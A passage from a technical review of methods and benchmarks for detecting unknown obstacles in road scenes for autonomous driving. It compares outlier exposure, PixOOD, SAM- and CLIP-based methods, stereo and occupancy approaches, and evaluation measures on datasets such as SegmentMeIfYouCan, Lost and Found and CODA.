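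That defence is plausible for a solid object with a clear outline, but weaker for spilled gravel. Testing it would require varying the stand-ins and measuring which new objects the network finds, and the Shoeb survey reports that little research has done this. Pasting can also leave traces, such as sharp edges or mismatched lighting, that a network could learn to detect instead of the object.

Outlier exposure can also make the network worse at labeling pixels of the known classes. The usual measure of this accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, and it averages the results over the classes. In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, Maximized Entropy lowered mIoU by 1.6 percentage points and RbA lowered it by 2.5.

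Nayal and colleagues had found that RbA barely reduced accuracy, from 82.25% to 82.20%. In the same network, two earlier methods reduced it more, DenseHybrid to 80.27% and PEBAL to 75.32%. The two teams' results for RbA conflict, perhaps because the teams retrained the network differently. Even a two-point loss may outweigh the benefit, since a car meets pedestrians and cyclists far more often than it meets lost cargo. UEM, another method, avoids the loss by putting the anomaly detector in a separate module and leaving the original network unchanged.

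### Distance from stored examples

Another way to avoid this drawback is to model only what is normal. A density model estimates how common a set of features is in the training data and flags whatever is rare. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso et al., 2024) trains a diffusion model on the features of known classes, without using outliers. But density models also flag unusual examples of known things, and they have sometimes assigned higher likelihood to images from a completely different dataset than to images like those they were trained on. Dividing the density for known things by a second density, for unknown things, reduces this problem.

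PixOOD makes that division without any examples of unknown objects. It works in the following steps:

1. A network called DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, converts each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into 1,024 numbers. PixOOD leaves DINOv2 itself unchanged.
2. During training, PixOOD condenses the patches of each class into at most 1,000 stored examples. One average per class would not be enough, because a wheel and a windscreen are both "car" but look nothing alike.
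3. For a new patch, it computes two numbers for each class: the logit from a small classifier, and the distance to the nearest stored example, d = minₖ ‖x − cₖ‖.
4. It compares how likely this pair z is for a known patch and for an unknown one, r(z) = p(z | known) / p(z | unknown), and flags the patch if r is below a threshold.

The density for known patches is a bell curve fitted to the training data. The density for unknown patches is a much broader bell curve that Vojíř and colleagues chose in advance. If both densities are correct, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson guarantees that no other test on the same two numbers can catch more unknown patches at the same rate of false alarms. However, the density for unknown patches is a guess, so the guarantee may not hold.

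PixOOD also converts r into a score. A score of 0.95 means that only 5% of known training patches have a ratio as low, so an engineer can set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. The actual rate will match the chosen one only while the road looks like the training data. The 2024 conference version of *PixOOD* calibrated each class separately. The later journal version adds a single model for all classes, which works better for searching the whole image.

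*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares features from several of DINOv2's 24 layers in another likelihood-ratio method and finds that layers 16 and 21 work best. Earlier layers capture too little of the image's content, and the last layer gives less information about individual pixels.

PixOOD's weaknesses come from evaluating each patch by its appearance. It can leave parts of large objects unflagged, and it flags known things that look new, such as mountains or a convertible with its roof open. It also misses normal-looking parts that are arranged wrongly. Vojíř and colleagues give the example of two switched cables in an industrial test. On a road, it would probably also miss a row of cars queuing for a closed ramp.

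### Segments and captions

Larger general-purpose networks can supply complete outlines and some information about what words mean, both of which the pixel scores lack. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained on more than a billion outlines in 11 million images. Given a point in an image, it outlines the object there without naming it.

Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues place a regular grid of points over the image and have SAM outline the object or region at each point. They discard duplicates and anything off the road, then describe each remaining segment with 2,048 numbers. In the best version of their method, they compare each segment with 10,000 stored segments of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. They label the whole segment an obstacle if its average similarity to the five nearest obstacles is at least as high as its average similarity to the five nearest road segments. This comparison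 doesn't require tuning a threshold, but it does require examples of obstacles.

Small objects can fall between the grid points. If the points were 64 pixels apart, one would land on a toy four pixels square in only about 1 of 256 placements. Missing an object is dangerous because the method counts anything without an outline as free road. Placing points only where another detector has flagged something would save time, but SAM would then miss everything that detector missed.

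CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text, measures how well an image matches a description. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use it mainly to reduce false alarms. Scores based on pixel statistics often flag clouds or oddly coloured trees, whose texture is unusual although their class is familiar. He and colleagues train Mask2Former's features to match CLIP's representation of each known class name, then combine three measures of fit:

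anomaly score = 1 − maxₖ (0.7 · confidence + 0.2 · match between pixel and text + 0.1 · match between whole image and text)

Suppose the network's confidence in its best class is 0.5 for both an autumn tree and a toy, and the whole image matches both class names at 0.3. If the tree's pixels match "vegetation" at 0.9 and the toy's best match is 0.2, the tree scores 0.44 and the toy 0.58. Confidence alone would give them the same score. But if the network is 99% confident that the toy is road, the toy's score falls to 0.24, because confidence counts most in the score. The method also uses outlier exposure, which relies on pasted objects, so its results do not show how much the text contributes without them.

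In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) add CLIP without retraining anything. They take Mask2Former's road mask, fill in its outline, and treat any gap inside as a candidate obstacle. CLIP compares each candidate with 19 descriptions, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one description gets more than 80% of the probability, the method dismisses the candidate as a known object. Otherwise, it gives the candidate an anomaly score of 0.99.

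Given only the 19 known descriptions, CLIP must match every object to one of them, much like a closed-set network, because its probabilities also sum to one. Yan and Elger therefore add optional descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". The method still relies on a gap in the road mask to find an object, so it misses the toy if Mask2Former has labelled it "road". It also identifies the road by a fixed query number, the 20th, which may change when engineers retrain the network.

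### Running speed

A car has to compute an anomaly score many times a second, on a computer that also runs its other software. Vojíř and colleagues report that PixOOD takes 4.7 seconds to process an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels at its most detailed setting and 1.2 seconds at its coarsest. At 120 km/h, a car travels 157 metres in 4.7 seconds and 40 metres in 1.2 seconds.

De Martino and colleagues made the method fast enough for a vehicle. With a smaller version of DINOv2 and images shrunk to 640 pixels on the longer side, it still ran at only 4.26 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded Nvidia computer. The main delay came from the likelihood ratio, which the original software calculated on the CPU, one class at a time. Moving that step to the GPU raised the speed to 16 frames a second. They then precomputed the scores for a grid of 200 × 200 possible values per class, so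 that the car only has to look them up, and compiled the whole program for the hardware at reduced numerical precision. This raised the speed to 75 frames a second, three times their target of 25. The timing excludes loading and preparing the image.

Shrinking an image from 2,048 to 640 pixels removes detail. A toy four pixels high becomes just over one pixel high, and each 14-pixel patch covers about 45 pixels of the original. De Martino and colleagues tested accuracy on road scenes only at full resolution, so they did not measure it for the set-up that ran at 75 frames a second. At 896 pixels, the system still ran at 35 frames a second.

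### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can sometimes detect an obstacle without recognising it, because most obstacles stand up from the road. Free-space detection determines only which parts of the road ahead are clear. In a camera image, it can do this by marking as an obstacle anything inside the road's outline that does not look like road. PixOOD can work this way if it measures distances only to its stored patches of road and pavement.

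Stereo cameras instead use geometry to detect that an object rises above the road. An object appears at different positions in two cameras mounted side by side, and the shift in pixels is the focal length in pixels times the distance between the cameras, divided by the distance to the object. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 20 cm apart, a toy 96 metres away shifts by 4.2 pixels. If the cameras are 1.4 metres above the ground and the toy is 20 cm tall, the asphalt visible over the top of it is 112 metres away and shifts by 3.6 pixels. A flat stain would shift by the same amount as the asphalt around it, so the 0.6-pixel difference is evidence that the toy has height. If the toy were 20 metres away, the difference would be 2.9 pixels.

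This test works equally well for a toy, a sofa or a fallen tree, but the cameras must be very precisely aligned. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues note that vibration can move the cameras independently of each other. Turning one camera by 0.017° shifts its image by 0.6 pixels, enough to make the toy appear 84 metres away instead of 96.

Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into boxes and estimate whether something fills each one. In the classical version, every new sensor reading updates the odds:

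new odds = old odds × p(reading | occupied) / p(reading | empty)

If the odds that a box is occupied start at 1 to 1,000, and each lidar return from it is ten times more likely when it is occupied, three returns raise the odds to even. A fourth raises them to 10 to 1. This assumes that the readings' errors are independent. Box size also matters, since a 20 cm toy fills only half the height of a 40 cm box. Newer systems use a neural network to predict occupancy from camera images. They do not need a class for the toy, but they learn from recorded traffic, so they may still mistake an unfamiliar low shape for empty space.

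These methods can detect a wider range of objects, but they give less information about what each object is. A plastic bag and a rock can fill the same box, yet a car should drive over the bag and brake or steer around the rock. An anomaly score has the same limitation because it marks an object only as unknown. The Shoeb survey makes a similar point about animals and lost cargo: a deer may move at any moment, and there has been little research on how a car should predict the behaviour of something it cannot identify. Tracking can show whether the object is moving now, but not whether it is about to move. Geometric methods can also miss floodwater entirely because its surface is flat, much like a road.

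A planner that brakes for every occupied box will brake for bags, risking a rear-end collision each time. To ignore bags safely, the system has to determine which objects are soft and light, which requires recognising what they are.

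## Tests on images of obstacles on the road

Researchers compare methods for flagging unknown objects by testing them on street images in which people have marked the obstacles pixel by pixel. The best methods now reach about 95% on one widely used measure, but scores depend heavily on where the images came from and which pixels are included in the score.

### Where the images come from

For Lost and Found, Pinggera and colleagues placed small objects on German streets and filmed them with the same kind of camera set-up as Cityscapes. The dataset can therefore test a network trained on Cityscapes on strange objects in familiar surroundings. The original labels mark children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), Chan, Lis and colleagues removed those images and some labelling errors. The cleaned test set has 1,043 images and 1,709 marked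 obstacles, but only seven types of object, because many images are neighbouring frames of the same video.

Fishyscapes, by Blum and colleagues, has two parts. One, called Static, contains Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection. The other uses images from Lost and Found, relabeled so that most of the frame counts in the evaluation, not only the road. StreetHazards, from the CAOS benchmark, uses fully simulated scenes for both training and testing, so its makers fully control what a network has seen before.

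Chan and colleagues considered synthetic images unrepresentative of real roads and assembled two sets of photographs. The first, the anomaly track, has 100 unstaged pictures from the web, of which 59 show only animals and 23 only unusual vehicles such as rickshaws. For the second, the obstacle track, the team put 31 different objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany and took 327 pictures. The anomalies fill about 14% of the pixels in the first set and 0.12% in the second. The team keeps the labels of both sets secret, and competitors submit their results for scoring.

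Two later benchmarks add information that these labels lack. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) outlines every object separately. The earlier labels often marked a flock of sheep as one region. With separate outlines, the number of marked anomalies in the anomaly track rose from 262 to 739. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) covers video. It adapts three existing datasets and adds a fourth, built from 12,480 frames of Apolloscape, a collection of recorded traffic in China.

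| Dataset | Source of the images | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staged on German streets | Boxes and other lost cargo |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into Cityscapes scenes | Animals, furniture and other everyday things |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | Computer models of objects |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Photographs from the web | Mostly animals, some unusual vehicles |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Staged on Swiss and German roads | Stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and others |
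| OoDIS | Relabelled from Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan | The same animals, toys and cargo, one by one |
| Apolloscape Road-Obstacle | Recorded traffic in China | Cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins; no toys or animals |

### Three ways to score a method

Two ratios describe the pixels that a method flags at a given threshold:

precision = anomalous pixels flagged / all pixels flagged

detection rate = anomalous pixels flagged / all anomalous pixels

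Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. It reaches 100% when every anomalous pixel scores higher than every normal one. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 0.3% on the obstacle track, where only road and obstacle pixels count. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

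Because AP and FPR95 count pixels, large objects dominate them. The component-level F1 score counts connected regions instead. For each marked obstacle, the scoring software takes the flagged regions that touch it and divides the shared area by the total area that obstacle and regions cover, leaving out any pixels that belong to another obstacle. The obstacle counts as found if this ratio exceeds a limit τ. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on obstacles is no more than τ. Then

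F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

and the published figure is the average over 11 values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

An image might show a sofa of 10,000 pixels and a toy of 100 pixels on a road of a million pixels. If a method scores the whole sofa above the road and the whole toy below it, it finds the sofa and misses the toy. Precision stays at 100% until the method has flagged all of the sofa, which is 10,000 of the 10,100 anomalous pixels, so AP is 99%. FPR95 is a perfect 0%, because the sofa alone makes up more than 95% of the anomalous pixels. Only the component score shows the miss, because one object found and one missed give an F1 of 2/3, or 67%.

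A low F1 can also come from loose outlines. If the toy covers 10 by 10 pixels and the method flags a 14 by 14 block around it, the ratio is 100/196, or 0.51. The toy counts as found at the six values of τ up to 0.50. At the other five, the toy counts as missed and the block counts as a false alarm. The average F1 is 55%, even though a car that reacted to the block would also have reacted to the toy.

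### Scores on two benchmarks

In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues compiled results for the obstacle track and for the cleaned version of Lost and Found. The table shows a selection of these results as percentages. "SAM segments" is the method that compares whole outlines from the Segment Anything Model with stored examples, and "embedding density" flags features that are rare in the training data.

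| Method | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 | F1 | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with outlier exposure | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| SAM segments | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| Maximized Entropy | 85.1 | 0.75 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
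| DaCUP | 81.5 | 1.1 | 46.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 51.1 |
| JSRNet | 28.1 | 28.9 | 11.0 | 74.2 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Embedding density | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.3 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 27.6 |

On the obstacle track, maximum softmax reaches an AP of 15.7% and RbA reaches 95.1%. SAM segments have an AP three points lower than RbA's but a much higher F1, 78.4% against 57.4%. SAM draws complete outlines, which raises its component-level F1. It is unclear from the average F1 how much of RbA's shortfall comes from missed obstacles rather than ragged edges or false alarms.

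By AP, RbA ranks first on the obstacle track and seventh on Lost and Found, and PixOOD's ranks are the reverse. RbA's FPR95 changes even more, from 0.08% to 22.6%. An obstacle-track image has roughly 810,000 road pixels, so 0.08% is about 650 wrongly flagged pixels per image, or a patch about 25 pixels square. A Lost and Found image has about 320,000 road pixels, so 22.6% is more than 70,000. RbA probably gave a small share of the obstacle pixels there the same low scores as ordinary asphalt, so catching them means flagging much of the road. The 100% FPR95 for SAM segments probably has a similar cause. The method treats anything without an outline as free road, so if SAM leaves more than 5% of the obstacle pixels without an outline, the only way to catch 95% of them is to flag everything.

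The AP of embedding density falls from 61.7% on Lost and Found to less than 1% on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues attribute such drops to the road surfaces, which look much like those of Cityscapes in Lost and Found but include gravel, bricks and cracked asphalt in the obstacle track. In their tests, results also varied with the surface for better methods such as Maximized Entropy, which had an AP of 98.6% on gravel, 64.3% on a motorway and 43.2% on a wet road reflecting the sun. Each of these three figures is based on 30 to 72 images.

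The methods in the table also use different segmentation networks, which makes them harder to compare. Shoeb and colleagues therefore tested three simple scores on a single network built on DINOv2. On Lost and Found, softmax entropy had an AP of 36.9%, maximum logit 60.2%, and Maximized Entropy, which uses outlier exposure, 85.4%. The last figure is slightly higher than that of PixOOD, the leader in the survey's table, and 7.5 points above the table's figure for Maximized Entropy. Some of the apparent progress between methods may therefore come from better segmentation networks.

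Newer results come mostly from small validation sets, which developers use to check their methods. In 2026, Yan and Elger reported an AP of 93.2% for their own method on the obstacle track's validation set, and listed 96.9% for another method, RPL+CoroCL. This set has only 30 images and is easier than the full test set. Maximum softmax scores 43.4% on the validation set and 15.7% on the test set. The two new figures therefore do not show an improvement on RbA's 95.1%.

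Yan and Elger's tables show how misleading results on pasted objects can be. PEBAL, which trains on pasted objects, has an AP of 92.1% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static but 58.8% on the real objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. In the survey, it has 5.0% on the obstacle track, where the roads are also unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because its images resemble the training images of outlier exposure. However, not every method benefits from the resemblance. RbA with outlier exposure scores 75.5% on the pasted objects and 70.8% on the real ones.

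### Counting the whole frame

The obstacle track and the usual version of Lost and Found score only pixels within the road region. In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues ran a PixOOD variant with a small DINOv2 network on Lost and Found and scored the same output with and without that restriction. AP fell from 87.46% on the road region to 0.20% on the full frame, and FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.12% on the full frame, so the variant did little better than chance.

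The obstacles are the same in both tests, so the threshold that catches 95% of their pixels is also the same. At that threshold the network flagged 1.81% of the road and 70.49% overall. The road fills about 15% of the image, so the network must have flagged roughly 83% of everything else. Most of that area is things like buildings, trees and sky, which are all Cityscapes classes. De Martino and colleagues conclude that the road-only test is too optimistic, because a deployed system has to process the whole image.

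The labels may explain a small part of the collapse. De Martino et al. describe Lost and Found as completely labelled, but Chan et al. and Nekrasov et al. report that its labels cover only the road and the obstacles. Away from the road, a network loses points for flagging the back of a traffic sign or an advertising post, even though neither belongs to a Cityscapes class, but such objects cannot fill 83% of the remaining image.

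Other full-frame results are much better, which suggests that the collapse has to do with this set-up. Yan and Elger report an AP of 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which scores about 81% of all pixels and leaves out ambiguous regions. De Martino and colleagues also trained the same PixOOD variant on railway scenes and tested it on full railway images with artificial obstacles. Its AP reached 46.8%, far above chance, but its FPR95 was still above 30%, so false alarms away from the track remained a serious problem.

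Several methods ignore everything outside the road area, which is one possible answer to the full-frame result. The benchmarks take this area from human labels, which always include the obstacle. On a car, another network has to mark the road area without leaving the obstacle out.

The mask must include the obstacle, because the detector examines only the area inside the mask. If a network correctly classifies a toy as not road, it leaves a hole in the road region, and the toy falls outside the mask. Yan and Elger fill in the road's outline, which solves this for a toy surrounded by asphalt. If the toy touches the kerb, the outline may bend around it and still leave it out.

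The mask must also stop at the edge of the road. In the PixOOD experiment, the network wrongly flagged 1.81% of road pixels, or about 5,800 per image. A mask 1% too large would include another 3,200 pixels, and at the off-road rate the network would flag about 2,700 of them. This would increase the number of wrongly flagged pixels by almost half.

Even a perfect mask delays the detection of animals approaching the road. A deer 10 metres from the road and running towards it at 10 metres a second stays outside the mask for one second, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres. Widening the mask to include the verge would detect the deer sooner but cause more false alarms. Shoeb and colleagues consider it an open question whether a car should search the whole image for unknown objects, or first find the road and then look for anything on it that isn't road.

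### Small regions and a distant toy

The standard software deletes every flagged region smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track, or 500 pixels on the anomaly track, before computing the component score. This does not affect AP or FPR95, and competitors may submit their own regions instead. Chan and colleagues say they based the limits on the smallest marked objects, but they list obstacles of only 18 pixels on the obstacle track in their analysis.

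The filter is meant to remove specks. With τ at 0.5, it cut Maximized Entropy's false alarms over the 327 images from 758 to 158 and raised its F1 from 31.1% to 55.7%. The method missed 177 of the 388 obstacles with or without the filter, so the filter removed no obstacle that the method had found. But a car would have to apply the same filter to get the same benefit, and would then ignore anything that appears smaller than 50 pixels.

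The camera in the earlier example has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so a toy 20 cm square covers (400/d)² pixels at d metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 120 km/h, that is about 17 pixels. A method that outlined the toy perfectly at that distance would get no credit, because the software would delete the region and count the toy as missed. The toy covers 50 pixels at 57 metres, but a car can stop in that distance only from about 90 km/h or less. For the toy to cover 50 pixels at 96 metres, the camera would need a focal length of about 3,400 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that the 50-pixel rule discards the fine detail for which engineers use segmentation, and lets methods scatter small false alarms without penalty.

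For their video benchmark, Rai and colleagues removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels from two staged datasets, Lost and Found and Street Obstacle Sequences. The example toy appears larger than that only within 27 metres. A car travelling at about 58 km/h can stop in that distance.

OoDIS includes objects as small as 10 pixels, which would include the toy at 96 metres, but the methods tested on it perform poorly on small objects. The best method Nekrasov and colleagues tested, UGainS, uses RbA to find suspicious areas and SAM to outline them. Its AP was 34.4% for objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels and 8.5% for smaller ones. The toy is in the smaller group at any distance beyond 13 metres.

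These figures use a different kind of AP, which ranks whole objects instead of pixels. A predicted outline counts as correct only if its overlap with a marked object reaches a set threshold, and the score is averaged over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. Small position errors therefore lower the score sharply for tiny objects. If a perfect outline four pixels square shifts sideways by one pixel, it shares only 12 of the 20 pixels that it and the object cover together. That 60% overlap fails most of the ten thresholds. A car might still brake correctly for such an outline, so an AP of 8.5% does not mean that the method missed 91.5% of small objects.

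### Thresholds chosen with the answers

The software needs a threshold to turn anomaly scores into regions. By default, it uses the secret labels of the test images to pick the threshold with the best pixel-level F1. FPR95 also depends on the labels, because setting a threshold that catches exactly 95% of the obstacle pixels requires knowing which pixels they are. Engineers can't set a car's threshold this way because they have to fix it in advance.

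AP can be calculated without choosing a threshold, so it does not show how precisely the threshold would need to be set. One method might give road pixels a score of 0.49 and obstacles 0.51, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both would have an AP of 100%. But if a wet road raises all scores by 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 makes the first method flag the entire road, while the second still works. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some published methods have a similarly narrow range of useful scores and that current measures do not show this.

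Chan and colleagues examined how the component score changes with the threshold. For most of the methods they plotted, the default threshold was within 0.05 of the best one. For maximum softmax it was 0.30 away, which lowered F1 by 4.1 points. These results support using the default threshold as a fair way to compare methods on one set of images. They don't show whether a threshold that suits dry asphalt also suits gravel or snow. Testing that would require setting the threshold on some roads and testing it on others.

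### Obstacles in video

A car's camera records an obstacle in many successive frames, and Rai and colleagues tested whether a network can use those frames. They compared 11 existing methods and two of their own on video. One of their own, CC-SAM2, adapts a video version of SAM and takes two frames at a time.

On the Apolloscape sequences, CC-SAM2 had an FPR95 of 3.9%, far better than the next method's 21.7%, but its AP was only 2.1%. AP can be this low despite a low FPR95 because obstacles fill just 0.02% of the counted pixels, or about 200 in a million. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, the method correctly flags 190 of those 200 but also wrongly flags 3.9% of the rest, about 39,000 pixels, so fewer than one flagged pixel in 200 lies on an obstacle.

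Rai and colleagues also measured consistency. They took the pixels that belong to an obstacle throughout a series of frames and calculated what share of them a method flags in every frame. A method that flagged everything would score perfectly, so they combined this with the same measure for the background. CC-SAM2 scored 8.3 on Apolloscape, against 1.9 for the next best method. On Lost and Found it scored 54.2, only slightly above the 52.1 for maximum logit, which treats each image separately. A method for single images had the best component F1 on that dataset, at 46.7% against 14.7% for CC-SAM2.

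Giving the network more frames reduced its average precision on Street Obstacle Sequences, from 65.3% with two frames to 16.9% with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames, taken about three times a second, were too far apart. A car at 120 km/h moves 11 metres between such frames, so a nearby obstacle changes greatly in size and position in the image. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that track objects at ten or more frames a second.

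### Whether the benchmarks are saturated

Shoeb and colleagues judge that the available datasets have saturated, meaning that they no longer separate good methods from better ones. This is fair for AP on the obstacle track. Six methods reach 92% or more, and a difference of one or two points could come from a handful of large objects.

Tests on small, separate objects are far from saturated on the other measures, and those objects matter most at motorway speed. The highest F1 in the survey is 78.4% on the obstacle track and 72.6% on Lost and Found. The best overall AP is 25.2% on OoDIS and 2.1% on the Apolloscape video. Strict scoring and rare obstacles lower both AP scores, but there is still plenty of room to tell methods apart.

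The survey's stronger criticism is that the scenes are too simple. For safety, researchers usually stage obstacles on quiet roads, so the datasets contain few objects that move, are partly hidden behind a car or lie in dense traffic. Shoeb and colleagues call for video datasets recorded with several sensors that include all three kinds of object.

The obstacle track is also limited by its variety, with only 31 objects. If those objects were a random sample of what lies on roads, a method that found all of them could still miss as many as 9% of other objects, at the 95% confidence level. The sample was not random, because Chan and colleagues chose from things they had available. They warn that a good result on their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real traffic.

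## Tests of object detectors and lidar on rare objects

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects rare objects from ordinary recorded traffic, whereas most of the obstacle photographs described so far show things that researchers put on a road themselves. Its 1,500 scenes come from the public collections KITTI (Germany), nuScenes (Singapore) and ONCE (China). They contain 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar street equipment, but some are dogs and other animals.

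### Finding rare objects in a million scenes

ONCE has about a million scenes, too many for people to search by eye. Li and colleagues wrote software to narrow them down, using lidar to find obstacles and cameras to discard familiar ones:

1. It deletes all lidar points at ground level and groups the rest into clusters. Two neighbouring points go into the same cluster unless the line between them runs nearly parallel to the laser beam, which would mean that one lies far behind the other.
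2. It projects each cluster onto the camera image and draws a box around it, leaving out clusters that are very small or far away.
3. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes removes boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings, vegetation or road.
4. An object detector removes boxes that match a car, person or other common object it has found.

Any remaining object is likely to be an obstacle that the lidar registered but the detector did not report. About 10% of the ONCE scenes passed this filter, and annotators kept 1,057, or roughly one in a thousand of all ONCE scenes. KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for uncommon objects, so people picked scenes from those datasets by hand.

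This selection makes the test harder because step 4 keeps whatever a good detector missed, and detectors generally score lower on the ONCE scenes than on CODA as a whole. But it also makes the test easier by removing some small objects. The ground filter is meant to drop tin cans and small branches, and step 3 removes a toy if the segmentation network labels it "road". Annotators restored some missed objects, but only in scenes they had already selected. CODA therefore provides little evidence about how well detectors find the small, low obstacles that are hardest to see from a distance.

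### A best score of 12.8%

CODA's main measure is mean average recall (mAR), where "recall" is these papers' usual term for the detection rate. mAR averages this rate over ten overlap limits from 50% to 95%, the same limits used for the whole-object AP in OoDIS.

False alarms do not lower the score, because annotators labelled only the rare objects and a correct box around an ordinary car would otherwise count as an error. This favours detectors that draw many boxes. The best result, 12.8%, came from the detector RetinaNet, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. It scored 4.8% when limited to ten boxes per image. It had reached 40.4% on BDD100K's own images.

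The detectors' training partly explains the low scores. One group was trained on six classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle), but more than 90% of CODA's objects fall outside them. A detector that perfectly boxed every object in those classes and nothing else would have scored below 10%. The main score ignores class names, so a box labelled "pedestrian" around a dog counts as a detection. A RetinaNet trained on the six classes scored 11.9%, so it must have boxed some unfamiliar objects under a wrong name. On familiar classes alone, these closed-set detectors scored between 24% and 35%, so unfamiliar classes explain only part of the difficulty.

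Detecting objects without classifying them did not help much. A region proposal network, the first stage of many detectors, marks anything that looks like an object and leaves classification to a later stage. It scored at most 10.6%, even with up to 1,000 boxes per image. This is probably because an unlabelled dog in a training image counts as background, so the network learns not to mark dogs.

ORE, an open-world detector, can label an object "unknown". It scored 8.3% overall, compared with 6.8% for the detector it builds on, but only 3.4% on unfamiliar objects that it had to label as unknown. On familiar classes, it scored 18.5%, below the original detector's 23.9%.

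### Detectors that work with words

Newer detectors learn from images paired with text, so they have a far larger vocabulary than any driving dataset. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (Lin, Wang and Tang, 2024) distinguishes open-set detectors, often called open-vocabulary, which need a list of object names to look for, from open-ended detectors, which generate the names themselves. The open-ended type suits driving because the objects that will be lying in the road can't be known in advance.

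Grounding DINO, a widely used detector of the first type, struggles to find unknown objects when its prompt does not describe them accurately, according to *UN-DETR* (2024). A vague prompt can still work on a simple scene. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested several such detectors on street obstacles. Grounding DINO reached an AP of 48% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. This strict form of AP ranks whole objects, so it is not comparable with the pixel scores above 90% on the same track. YOLO-World did well on medium and large objects but much worse on small ones.

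*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add unusual objects to scenes from the Lost and Found dataset. Given the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO detected some of these objects and missed others.

Lin and colleagues built an open-ended detector, VL-SAM, from two existing networks, a vision-language model and SAM. The vision-language model describes the scene and lists the objects in it. For each name on the list, the software extracts an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influenced that word. It then picks points from the map, and SAM outlines the object at those points.

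On CODA, VL-SAM scored 40.1% mAR without any training on driving data, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 18.4%. To find the highest score SAM could reach, Lin and colleagues gave it the correct box for every object. It then scored 54.1% mAR, so VL-SAM achieved about three quarters of that maximum. SAM scored 94.1% when a 50% overlap with the annotators' box counted as a match, but its average across stricter thresholds was lower because its outlines rarely fit those boxes exactly.

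The method is less useful for a car than the 40.1% score makes it look. The score does not count false alarms, and a model asked to list everything in view may produce many. The method is also slow because it uses a model with 17 billion parameters, splits each image into quarters to catch small objects, and repeats the process with ten sets of questions.

Later versions of VL-SAM have improved quickly, though the newest figures come from general photographs rather than road scenes. *VL-SAM-V2* (2025) shows the model outlining sacks and cranes in CODA images. On rare classes in LVIS, a photo collection with over 1,000 kinds of object, average precision (AP) rose from 23.4% for the original VL-SAM to 54.0% for the strongest version in *VL-SAM-v3* (2026).

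Detectors with a larger vocabulary also do worse in ordinary traffic. *OpenAD* (2024) labelled rare objects in 3D in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. Specialised driving detectors did better than open-world models on scenes like their training data, but worse in new surroundings and on new classes. *OpenAD* therefore proposes combining the two.

### Answers in place of boxes

CODA-LM, released in 2024, extends this work to vision-language models. A model describes the whole scene, describes one marked object, and suggests what the driver should do, instead of drawing boxes. The dataset has 9,768 images, according to *AppleVLM* (2026). A language model grades each answer by how closely its meaning matches a reference answer. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) gives the grading scale as 1 to 100.

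*Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports three scores for the model UniVLT, apparently on a scale of 1 to 10: 5.18 for whole scenes, 7.25 for marked objects and 5.62 for driving advice. Its whole-scene score was the highest in the comparison. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, scored highest on advice, although it did worse than UniVLT on both perception tasks. *Towards Safe Mobility* infers that good advice does not always need the most accurate perception. Another explanation is that generic advice, such as slowing down and keeping a distance, matches the reference answer in most scenes, even if the model has not detected the hazard.

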